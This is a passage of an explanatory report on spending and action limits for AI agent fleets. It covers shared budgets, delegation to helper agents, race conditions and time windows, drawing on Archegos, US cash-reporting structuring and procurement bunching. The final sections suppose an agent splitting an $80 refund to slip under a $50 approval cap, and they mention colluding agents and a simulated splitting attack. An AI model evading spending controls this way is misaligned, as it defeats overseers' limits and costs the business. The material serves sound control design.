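The conversion rates would be hard to defend, though. Suppose the retailer counts each deleted customer record as $10 and keeps its daily budget of $120,000. On a day without refunds, the agents could delete 12,000 records, so if the retailer has only 10,000 customers, they could delete every customer's record and stay within the budget. The last records deleted are also worth more than the first, because a shop can cope with losing a few customers' details but not all of them.

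Chen's results point to the same problem. Letting agents use half of their risky authority required a reserve of 289 units for refunds and 6,457 for databases, about 22 times as much. A shared budget large enough for ordinary database work would hardly limit refunds. Chen also keeps a separate budget for reading data, because the system does not put a number on a loss of privacy.

Separate limits seem better for effects that the retailer wouldn't trade for one another. It could allow $120,000 of refunds and 20 deleted records a day, and require a person's approval before any customer data leaves the company. For outages, it could set a minimum number of working servers, as Amazon did.

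The agents could still reach several limits on the same day, so the retailer has to be able to withstand the combined harm. It also has to refuse any action whose effects no limit covers, or an agent could do unlimited harm of a kind nobody had thought to count.

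## Whose actions should be added together, and over what period?

A limit on a total affects only the actions that count towards it. The retailer's $120,000 budget covers one fleet for one day, so it excludes refunds issued by another department's agents or a minute after midnight.

### From one agent to every user

A company can keep a total for a single agent, for everyone who uses a service, or for something in between.

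| Total kept for | Stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | An agent stuck in a loop | 200 agents with the same faulty feed |
| One task | A task that never ends | An agent that keeps starting new tasks |
| One team | A faulty fleet | The same fault in another team's agents |
| One organisation | A fault that affects several teams | One agent's errors, if they are small beside the total |
| All users of a service | A fault in software that many firms share | Users who divide their activity among several services |

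A limit on the total across many agents can be slow to catch a fault in one of them. Suppose one refund agent gets stuck at midnight and pays out $50 every minute, while the other 199 work normally. The fleet then pays out about $105 a minute instead of $56, so it takes 19 hours to reach the $120,000 limit. By then the faulty agent has paid out $57,000. A limit of $1,000 a day on each agent, two and a half times what an agent pays out on average, would stop it after 20 minutes. The retailer needs both the fleet limit and the per-agent limit.

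*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) points out that a company that buys from several AI providers also can't rely on any one provider's cap, because no provider can add up what the company spends with the others.

Totals can also be separate for each currency. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment system for agents that keeps a separate limit for each digital currency on each blockchain and never converts between them. If an owner allows $100 a day in the same digital dollar on each of three blockchains, the agent can spend $300 a day.

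### Archegos, March 2021

Archegos Capital Management invested Bill Hwang's personal fortune. In 2021, about a dozen banks each had their own limits on the firm, and together they lost billions of dollars.

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022), Archegos made most of its bets through total return swaps. In these contracts, the bank pays the client if a share rises and the client pays the bank if it falls. The banks bought the shares to hedge, and Archegos had to put up only a fraction of their value. In the year from March 2020, Archegos's own money grew from $1.6 billion to $36 billion, and its positions grew from about $10 billion to more than $160 billion. Divided equally among twelve banks, those positions would have been about $13 billion each.

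Each bank knew what Archegos held with it, but little or nothing about the rest. Public disclosure rules didn't help much, because they applied to anyone who owned more than 5% of a company's shares, and Archegos usually switched to swaps when it came close to 5%. Its chief risk officer sent round a daily report to make sure it never owned more than that. But if twelve banks each have exposure to 5% of a company's shares, their combined exposure is 60%. By late March 2021, Archegos's shares and swaps together amounted to more than half of ViacomCBS and more than 70% of GSX Techedu, an education company.

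The banks asked Archegos about the rest of its portfolio, and it lied to them. The CFTC alleged that Archegos repeatedly gave false figures for its largest position, which had reached about 70% of the fund's net value. The banks could not get the right figure from anyone else. CSFME, a research group that studies financial markets, notes that Archegos had no duty to report its total exposure, its swaps or how many lenders it had.

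When some of the shares fell in late March, the banks demanded more money than Archegos could pay. It defaulted, and the sale of its positions in large blocks drove prices down further. Fortune (2021) reported that Goldman Sachs had reduced its exposure before the other banks and expected no material loss, while Credit Suisse and Nomura warned of significant losses. The Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals* puts the alleged losses at more than $10 billion. In November 2024, a court sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison.

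Stricter limits at each bank would have reduced the losses even without a combined total. But a bank that wanted to know how much ViacomCBS stock might be sold at once had to rely on what its client told it. A company can likewise miss the total without any fraud if five departments each give the same agent a $10,000 budget and nobody adds them up.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

An agent with a large job often hands parts of it to other agents. If each helper gets its own full limit, the first agent can multiply its effective limit just by creating more helpers.

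*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes that when a parent agent hands work to a helper, the helper also inherits whatever the parent has already used of its limits. A gateway outside the agents keeps a signed record with ceilings on the number of handovers, the total "blast radius" (how much damage the actions could do), irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations of work across different domains, and computing cost. A helper's ceilings can't be higher than its parent's, and by default the blast-radius ceiling falls by 30% at each handover.

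Suppose an agent has a blast-radius ceiling of 10 points and has used 2, so it has 8 left. Its helper gets a ceiling of 7 and starts with 2 points used, which leaves 5. Muruaga proves that under these rules no agent can reach more than the agent that gave it the work.

However, the proof covers only a single chain of agents, not helpers that work in parallel. If the agent in the example creates three helpers, each has 5 points left. Together they could use 15 points, although their parent had only 8, unless the gateway also counts all three helpers' use against a shared total.

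Muruaga's software gave the expected result in all 99 test scenarios, which had chains of two to eight handovers. It also blocked 23 of 24 forbidden variants in a set of attacks Muruaga designed. The one it missed split its steps between two sessions, and the software starts a new record for each session.

To keep helpers within a common limit, a parent has to give up whatever it hands over. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) states the rule for each parent:

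*parent's own spending* + *sum of its helpers' budgets* ≤ *parent's budget*

If every parent follows this rule, the whole tree stays within the first agent's budget, because each helper's budget has to cover everything below it. Software can check this before any agent starts work. *Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests holding back 10–15% for unexpected costs and dividing the rest equally if nobody knows how big each part of the job is. With $1,000, a 10% reserve and three helpers, each helper gets $300. Unspent money goes back into a common pool.

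Programmers can get even this subtraction wrong. *Concordat* (2026), which presents a software library for agents, reports that an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could raise its own allowance by $50 by allocating minus $50 to a helper.

Several helpers may also try to spend the same money at once. Khan catalogued 110 entries from public bug reports, including 63 confirmed budget overruns by agents. This problem appears in 11 of the 110. In Khan's test, helpers without any coordination overspent in all 30 runs. Three coordinated versions never overspent, including one that used an ordinary counter that only one helper could use at a time. Khan's own version uses the programming language Rust, in which a program can't be built if it spends a budget after giving it away. Its main advantage is that a programmer can't forget to include the coordination.

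Lost messages can cause agents to exceed a shared budget even when each step seems reasonable. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a budget of two payments, one for each of two helpers. The second helper makes its payment. The first sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost. After a while, the controlling software treats the first helper as failed and returns its allowance to the pool. The second helper spends that allowance, and then the first helper's payment goes through, making three payments from a budget of two.

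Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep charging for a payment until the payment system confirms what happened to it. If nobody can ever find out, the system writes the money off and never returns it to the pool. At every moment, the accounts must satisfy

*available* + *in transit* + *reserved* + *uncertain* + *spent* + *written off* = *issued*

Zhu and Wang also show that when helpers lose contact with one another, they can safely keep spending only if each already has its own share. If only one payment remains and two disconnected helpers are both allowed to make it, neither can tell whether the other already has. The drawback of separate shares is that a few lost replies can tie up money the agents never spent. They tested the design with simulated crashes, not with a company's live agents.

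### Windows and resets

A fixed window resets at a set time, such as midnight. A rolling window always covers the same length of time up to the present, such as the past 24 hours.

Suppose the retailer's $120,000 limit resets at midnight. At 23:56 the fleet has paid out $80,000 that day, and the price feed fails. The agents pay out the remaining $40,000 in four minutes. Then the limit resets, and they pay out another $120,000 by 00:12. The retailer has lost $160,000 in 16 minutes under a limit of $120,000 a day. If the fleet had spent nothing that day and the feed had failed at 23:48, the loss would have been $240,000, twice the limit and the most a fixed window can allow around a single reset.

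A rolling 24-hour limit stops the fleet after about the first $40,000. The total doesn't reset at midnight, because the $120,000 from the past 24 hours still counts. As the previous day's refunds drop out of the window, money becomes available at an average of $56 a minute.

Rolling windows have their own drawbacks. The software has to store the time of each refund, whereas a fixed window needs only a running total. The $40,000 of mistaken refunds also stays in the total for a full day. Even after someone repairs the feed, the fleet can pay out only as much as drops out of the window, so a slightly busier day would leave some customers waiting for refunds.

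Peng requires the system that keeps the total to also supply the time of each request, because an agent that set the time itself could choose which past payments counted toward the total.

AESP uses rolling 24-hour and seven-day spending limits, and owners can also restrict payments to certain hours. Neither kind of window limits how fast agents can spend within it. Wang warns that an attacker could queue up payments and spend the whole remaining daily budget within seconds of the start of the permitted hours.

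A token bucket limits speed as well. It works like an account with a maximum balance of *b*, which refills at a steady rate *r*. Each action takes its amount out of the bucket, and the system refuses any action larger than the balance. In any period of length *T*, the agents can spend at most

*b* + *r* × *T*

because the bucket holds at most *b* at the start of the period, and only *r* × *T* can flow in during it.

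Suppose the retailer chooses a bucket of $10,000 that refills at $80 a minute. The table shows the most the fleet can pay out, including genuine refunds, after the feed fails at 23:56.

| Limit | In the first hour | In the first 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 a day, reset at midnight | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| $120,000 in any 24 hours | About $43,000 | $120,000 |
| Token bucket | $14,800 | $125,200 |

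The token bucket does much better in the first hour, when staff are least likely to have noticed the fault, but it works best when refunds come at a steady rate. If half of a normal day's refunds came between noon and 4 p.m., the fleet would pay out about $167 a minute, and a full bucket would empty in just under two hours. The retailer could use a larger bucket or a faster refill in the afternoon, but it would lose more if the feed failed then.

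### Checks that happen at the same time

A limit can count the right agents' actions over the right period and still fail because of stale authorization. In Peng's example, two agents both spent their team's last credit, bringing the team's total to 11 out of 10.

Peng calls the condition that rules this out "policy-state serializability". Handling many requests at once must give a result that the system could have reached by handling them one at a time, checking each against the rules immediately before it took effect. If one request finished before another began, they must stay in that order. For the two agents, whichever payment goes first brings the team to 10 credits and the system refuses the other, so neither order gives a total of 11.

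The simplest way to meet the condition is to process requests one at a time, but then teams with separate budgets delay one another. Peng's software, MasuGate, instead requires a list of the shared figures that each type of action reads or changes. It locks only those figures while it checks and carries out a request. A team's payments then go through one at a time, even if they come from different accounts, but they don't delay another team's payments.

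Peng tested this with scripted requests to a real database, without any language models. In one test, 256 transfers drew on a budget with room for 50. When the software looked up the total, checked it and then paid, an average of 79 went through. The result was similar, 81, when the Cedar policy engine did the check using a total attached to each request. MasuGate and a single lock on the whole system each allowed exactly 50.

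Those two differed in speed. In a test with 16 separate budgets, where each action took ten milliseconds, MasuGate handled 86 transfers a second and the single lock handled 53. When the actions took no time, the single lock was slightly faster. A small retailer with one budget would gain little from MasuGate's more complicated design.

A company also has to protect every total its rules use. In another test, 256 simulated purchases had to respect each user's daily cost limit, each team's budget and the available stock. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit kept every user within the cost limit because it checked and charged that figure in one step. But it checked team budgets and stock separately from the purchases. On average, it allowed 72 purchases, and 13 of them broke a rule. Omnigent allowed 108, and 41 broke a rule. MasuGate allowed 71, all valid. Peng deliberately concentrated half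 the purchases on the same teams and items, so a company whose purchases overlap less would have fewer such errors.

### Approvals that go out of date

Suppose the retailer's fleet has paid out $80,000 of its $120,000, and a manager is considering a batch of refunds worth $30,000. While the manager decides, the agents pay out another $15,000. If the system acts on the manager's approval without rechecking the total, the total reaches $125,000.

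The system can recheck the total after the manager answers, and then refuse the batch. This keeps the limit, but the manager has reviewed the batch for nothing and the customers have to wait. Or the system can reserve the $30,000 when it asks the manager, which leaves the agents only $10,000 to spend until the answer comes.

Peng compared these remedies in a simulation where each approval took one second and other requests competed for the same budget. Every approval was out of date on arrival when the system used rechecking, but none was when it used reservations. The 100% failure rate reflects the design of the test, which always supplied a competing request, but the result does show that rechecking can prevent overspending without ensuring that an approved action can still go ahead.

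Reservations slowed other work in the busiest test, which had 64 teams. Only 12% of unrelated transfers finished within the second, compared with 18% under rechecking. Reservations also tie up money until the manager answers. It seems sensible for the retailer to reserve the money for about an hour, then release it and recheck the total if the manager answers later.

Rechecking can also be too strict. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, distinguish between checking whether anything has changed and checking whether the facts that matter have changed. If the fleet pays out one $20 refund while the manager is deciding, the first check would cancel the approval, but the second would allow it because the $30,000 still fits.

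The approver may also change their mind before the agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tests a second check at the system that carries out the action. In one test, this check blocked three attempts that had passed the first check, including one where the approver had withdrawn permission between the two.

### Totals that no single firm can compute

Routine actions by agents at different companies can have a large combined effect. Suppose 50 retailers each have one purchasing agent, and a false price alert leads every agent to order $20,000 of the same goods. Each order is well within the retailer's budget, but together they total $1 million and may empty the supplier's warehouse.

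The supplier is in the best position to limit this total. It receives every order, so it doesn't have to trust anyone's reports, and it can refuse an order before shipping the goods. If the agents order from many suppliers, a payment company that handles most of the transactions might be able to limit the total instead. The AI company whose model the agents use is in a weaker position. It processes requests from many firms, but it may not know which requests led to a purchase, and some firms will use another company's model.

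If no single business handles enough of the activity, a regulator or a jointly owned body would have to collect the figures. Such a body could have added up Archegos's positions from the banks' records, without asking Archegos. Companies could reasonably object because the figures would reveal their plans to an outsider, and a mistake in the common total could stop all of them at once. A regulator could instead give each company a fixed share of the total, as a broker can divide a customer's limit among exchanges, but any unused part of a company's share would be wasted.

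Whoever keeps the total also has to know which agents belong together. AESP gives each agent a certificate signed by its owner, which could be used to add up the payments made by all of an owner's agents. But it also uses a new address for each payment to protect the owner's privacy, so outsiders can't easily link the payments. The owner's software can still enforce a limit, but a supplier or regulator would need the owner's help to add up the payments. Wang also leaves open what to do when a buyer's agent and a seller's agent collude, because the software checks each agent only against its own owner's rules.

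## How people behave when they know the limit

If people know that a check begins at a certain amount, some will stay just below it and others will split a large action into smaller ones. NATO officials suspected Russia of splitting its 2017 Zapad exercise in this way. In share markets, the magnet effect may draw prices towards a threshold, but people who want to avoid a check try to stay below the threshold.

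American banks have more than 50 years' experience of this, because everyone can look up the amount of cash that a bank must report.

### The $10,000 cash report

Banks, casinos and some other businesses in the US must file a report with the Treasury when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The report goes into a database that the police can search. Filing it doesn't stop the transaction or mean that the customer is accused of anything.

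The Treasury set the $10,000 amount in 1972 and kept no record of its reasons, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by GAO, which examines federal spending for Congress. The Treasury may have copied a 1945 rule that also used $10,000 but let banks leave out transactions they judged normal for the customer.

In 1987, the Treasury told banks to add transactions together because people were splitting them. *Aggregation*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), gives the current wording. If a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same day, the bank must report the $11,000, provided it knows that both deposits are for the same person. If the customer deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000, the bank doesn't have to report them, because it adds up cash in and cash out separately. It also doesn't have to report deposits of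 $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday, because it only combines transactions from the same business day.

Structuring, a separate criminal offence, covers that last gap. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids arranging transactions "for the purpose of evading" the report. FinCEN (2025), the Treasury's financial-crime agency, explains that the ban applies to any amount, at any number of banks, over any number of days. The Monday and Tuesday deposits are therefore a crime if the customer split the cash to avoid the report, but legal if the customer simply received it on those days. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another law or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

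The offence of structuring has no time window or minimum amount, so customers can't get around it by waiting a day. But someone has to work out why the customer made the transactions. Banks must file a separate suspicious activity report if they have reason to suspect structuring. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that a series of transactions near $10,000 is not enough by itself to require one.

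### Costs and results

Financial firms filed 20.9 million cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year. GAO used the Treasury's estimates to calculate an average cost of about $3.40 per report. A few banks and credit unions thought this was reasonable, but others estimated $10 to $81. The annual total could therefore be from $71 million to $1.7 billion.

Most of the reports go unread. In 2023, law-enforcement agencies opened fewer than 3% of those filed over the previous ten years. Still, an estimated 91% of the agencies called the reports important to their work. Tax investigators attributed 40 pandemic-relief fraud investigations, involving about $66 million, to projects that used them. But about 90% of agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, though not always as efficiently.

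The number of reports police open probably understates the benefit of the $10,000 reporting rule. Many officials told GAO that criminals know about the rule, and that their efforts to avoid it make them easier to catch in other ways. In 2023, financial firms filed more than 575,000 suspicious activity reports about structuring to stay below the threshold. A known limit can therefore be useful even if no criminal exceeds it, as long as someone watches for attempts to stay below it.

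However, many people who stay below the limit got their money legally. Bank staff told GAO that some customers dislike giving personal details and will break up a large deposit when they hear about the form. A shopkeeper who does this may be committing a federal crime even though the money came from selling groceries.

TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, found that the tax service had often enforced structuring laws against people whose money was legal. ABA Banking Journal (2017) reports that in 83% of the sampled investigations from 2012 to 2015, the money was legal and the auditors found no tax offence, and that the government kept $17.3 million from these 231 cases, or about $75,000 each. It reports illegal activity or money from illegal sources in only 9.4% of the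 investigations.

The IRS replied that it had broken no law, because structuring is an offence regardless of where the money came from. But it had changed its policy in October 2014 and no longer seizes legal income solely because someone structured it, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*.

### The threshold in 2026

The $10,000 figure has never risen with prices. Its 1972 value was equivalent to $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculated that a threshold at that level would have removed at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have removed 65% of those filed in 2023. Law-enforcement agencies mostly want to keep the present figure, arguing among other things that a higher threshold would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the threshold.

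eCFR still showed $10,000 in August 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2025), a bill that a committee sent to the full House in March 2026, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The regulatory news service MLex reports that members of both parties pressed FinCEN's director for an increase, but the agency had left it out of a related proposal. In September, the Treasury was still only considering one, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). It was also thinking about taking into account how long a bank has known the customer, which would bring back some of the judgement that the 1945 rule allowed.

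The Treasury has instead lowered the reporting threshold near the Mexican border. In March 2025, it ordered certain money services businesses there, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, to report cash transactions above $200. It raised the threshold to $1,000 that September (Orrick, *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K*, 2025) and issued a similar order for parts of Texas and New Mexico a year later (Blankenship, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, 2026). A lower threshold makes splitting transactions more tedious. Moving $10,000 without a report takes at least 50 transactions at the $200 threshold and 11 at the $1,000 one. But a lower threshold also produces far more reports about ordinary customers, and anyone willing to drive can avoid it by using a business outside the area.

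### Bunching below a limit

Economists can detect this behaviour without knowing anyone's motives. They count the transactions in each narrow size band. Without a limit, the counts should change smoothly from one band to the next. If people avoid the limit, the counts will be higher than expected just below it and lower than expected just above it, a pattern called bunching.

To measure it, the economists fit a smooth curve to the bands further away and use it to predict what the bands near the limit would have contained. Then

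*excess* = Σ (*observed count* − *predicted count*)

where the sum covers the bands just below the limit.

Suppose a city must hold an open competition for any contract above €1 million. The curve predicts 50 contracts in the band just below €1 million and 48 in the band just above, but the city awarded 80 and 18. That is 30 more than predicted below the limit and 30 fewer above it, so officials probably lowered the values of about 30 contracts. If there were 60 extra contracts below the limit and still 30 missing above it, officials would more likely have split each large contract into two smaller ones.

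Palguta and Pertold (2017) used this method on public contracts in the Czech Republic. A reform in 2006 let public bodies choose which firms to invite if a contract's expected value was below a new threshold. Contracts for construction and services then bunched just below the thresholds, as did contracts for goods to a lesser degree. Manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to an anonymous firm, meaning one that could hide its owners.

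Palguta's *Concealed Ownership of Contractors, Manipulation of Tenders* examines more than 15,300 tenders that joint-stock companies won between 2005 and 2010. After the reform, manipulation increased much more for companies with anonymous owners than for the others. One would expect this if officials were steering contracts to friends, although some owners may have had innocent reasons for staying anonymous.

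The reform makes this stronger evidence than a single year's data would be. Contracts can cluster at a round number such as €1 million because people like round numbers, but that preference wouldn't suddenly appear in 2006. In *Discretion and political favoritism*, Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) similarly used two later changes to the Czech thresholds, in 2012 and 2016, and combined data on construction contracts with records of firms' political ties.

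*Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found substantial bunching in Italian public works, but only in administrations led by appointed rather than elected officials. Both groups faced the same thresholds, so a limit's effect depends partly on who is subject to it. The manipulation also led to more auctions in which officials restricted who could bid.

Bunching shows that people avoid a rule, but they may have good reasons. An official might keep a contract below the limit to favour a cousin, or to repair a school roof before winter without months of paperwork. Comparing contracts just below the limit with those just above it can't show which motive is more common. Palguta and Pertold point out that officials have chosen which side of the limit each contract falls on, so the two groups differ from the start.

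In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (2021), the economist Rodrigo Carril studied US federal purchasing, where officials can use simpler procedures below a set amount. He found that purchases bunched below this threshold. He estimated that the stricter rules above it prevented some waste, but that this benefit was modest compared with the cost of complying. By his estimates, the government would do better with a considerably higher threshold, which would give officials more discretion.

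His result and the Czech one are compatible, since officials in one country may be more trustworthy or better supervised than those in another. A company that finds its agents or employees bunching below a limit should therefore check what the transactions were for before lowering the limit, because it may already be too low.

### Contactless cards

European rules on contactless payments limit splitting regardless of the payer's purpose. A customer can tap a card to pay up to €50 without entering a PIN. Because a thief could split a large purchase into many small ones, the rules add a second limit. The customer has to authenticate, usually with the PIN, either once the payments since the last authentication pass €150 or after five payments in a row. The card provider chooses which of these two limits to apply.

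A thief with a stolen card can spend about €150 under the first version and €250 under the second. Waiting until midnight doesn't help, because only entering the PIN resets the total. An honest customer who makes six small purchases on the way to work has to enter the PIN too, but isn't suspected of anything.

In Britain, the equivalent limits had been £100 for one payment and £300 or five payments in a row. In March 2026, the FCA began to let card providers with good fraud controls choose their own limits. It wanted rules that could keep up with prices and technology and give firms and customers more choice. Providers generally have to refund payments made by a thief, which already protected customers and also gives providers a good reason to choose their limits carefully.

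The retailer could copy the European design by requiring a person to check the refunds whenever the fleet has paid out $20,000 since the last check. On a normal day, when the agents pay out $80,000, staff would make about four checks. If the price feed failed, the agents would reach the next check within two minutes, however they divided the refunds.

### Remedies for splitting

Adding up related actions is the most direct remedy, but someone has to decide which actions are related. Banks have struggled with this. Some record who makes a deposit of $500 or more, in case that person returns later in the day, while three large banks told GAO that they don't collect this information below $10,000. One bank's reports sometimes named more than 750 parties, and investigators complained that such reports can lump together unrelated transactions. The retailer could add up refunds by customer, but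 a family that shares an account might then reach the limit after several honest returns. If the retailer published how it groups refunds, the family could at least predict this.

Random checks below the line work even when nobody can tell which actions belong together. If staff check a fraction *q* of refunds, the probability that they check at least one of *m* mistaken refunds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

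With *q* at 1%, staff would check 40 refunds on a normal day. If someone splits $500 into ten refunds of $50, the chance that staff check at least one is 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single $500 refund if the limit allowed it. When the price feed fails, the fleet makes 200 mistaken refunds a minute. Staff have an 87% chance of selecting at least one in the first minute, but they still have to recognise the mistake.

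Checking claims at random is only slightly unfair if everyone has the same chance of a check. Two customers with identical claims may wait different lengths of time, but the retailer can explain the rule openly. It should use software to choose which claims to check, because staff may single out customers they dislike.

Undisclosed limits, which Sahoo suggests for military agents, prevent people from aiming just below a number. But they don't tend to stay secret, because anyone who makes enough requests can learn roughly where the limit is from the refusals, and 200 agents make a lot of requests. Honest people also can't plan around a secret limit. A customer owed $50 might get it at once on Monday but have to wait on Tuesday, and staff wouldn't be allowed to explain why.

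Secrecy also makes evasion harder to punish. Structuring is an offence only if someone meant to evade the threshold, which is difficult to show if they didn't know about it. A secret limit therefore works much better for a monitoring alarm, which only prompts someone to look, than for a rule people can be punished for breaking.

The last remedy is to remove the sudden jump at the limit. Under the $50 cap, a refund of $50 needs no approval and a refund of $51 does, so one dollar makes all the difference. Suppose the retailer instead reviews refunds with a probability that rises steadily with their size:

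*probability of review* = *amount* / $1,000

If the chance of review is proportional to the amount, with a 5% chance for a $50 refund, a $500 refund has a 50% chance. Ten $50 refunds lead to half a review on average, the same as one $500 refund. The chance that at least one of the ten is reviewed is 40% rather than 50%, so splitting still helps a little, but much less than under a fixed cap. The irreversibility budget resisted the simulated splitting attack for a similar reason.

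The drawback is that a few large mistakes will get through. Half of all $500 refunds would go unreviewed, which the retailer may not be able to accept. It could keep a hard cap at some higher amount, but people would then have a reason to stay below that one. Customers may also find a sliding probability harder to understand than "we check everything above $50". A charge against a budget is more predictable, because the same refund always uses the same amount of the budget.

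### AI agents near a limit

There is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 about whether AI agents change their behaviour near a limit they know about. In the simulated splitting attack, the agents divided their transfers because the researchers had programmed them to. Khan's collection covers agents that overran their budgets, so it offers little evidence about agents that stayed just below a limit. Nobody seems to have published a bunching study of a company's agents.

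AI agents' payments could plausibly bunch just below an approval limit too. Suppose a customer is owed $80 and the refund tool rejects anything above $50. An agent trying to finish the job might pay $50 now and $30 a minute later, without intending to deceive anyone. A rule like the one against structuring would fit this case badly because it depends on the agent's purpose, which is hard to establish, and the retailer loses the same amount either way. A limit on the total refunded per order would block the second payment regardless of the reason for it.

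The retailer could also look in its own records for bunching just below its $50 cap. Suppose 2% of refunds were between $45 and $50 before it introduced the cap, and 6% are now. With 4,000 refunds a day, that is 240 instead of 80. Comparing the two periods works better than fitting a smooth curve, because many products cost $49.99 and their refunds would cluster there even without a cap. Staff could then check whether customers with refunds in that range also received second refunds. The agents may not be causing the increase, since customers also learn that claims below $50 go through without questions.

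Hiding the cap from the agents would probably make things worse. The payment system enforces it either way, so knowing the cap gives the agents no extra authority. An agent that knows the cap can pass an $80 refund to a person straight away, while one that doesn't will only see its request fail and may keep trying, much as the accounting agent did with its corrupted record.
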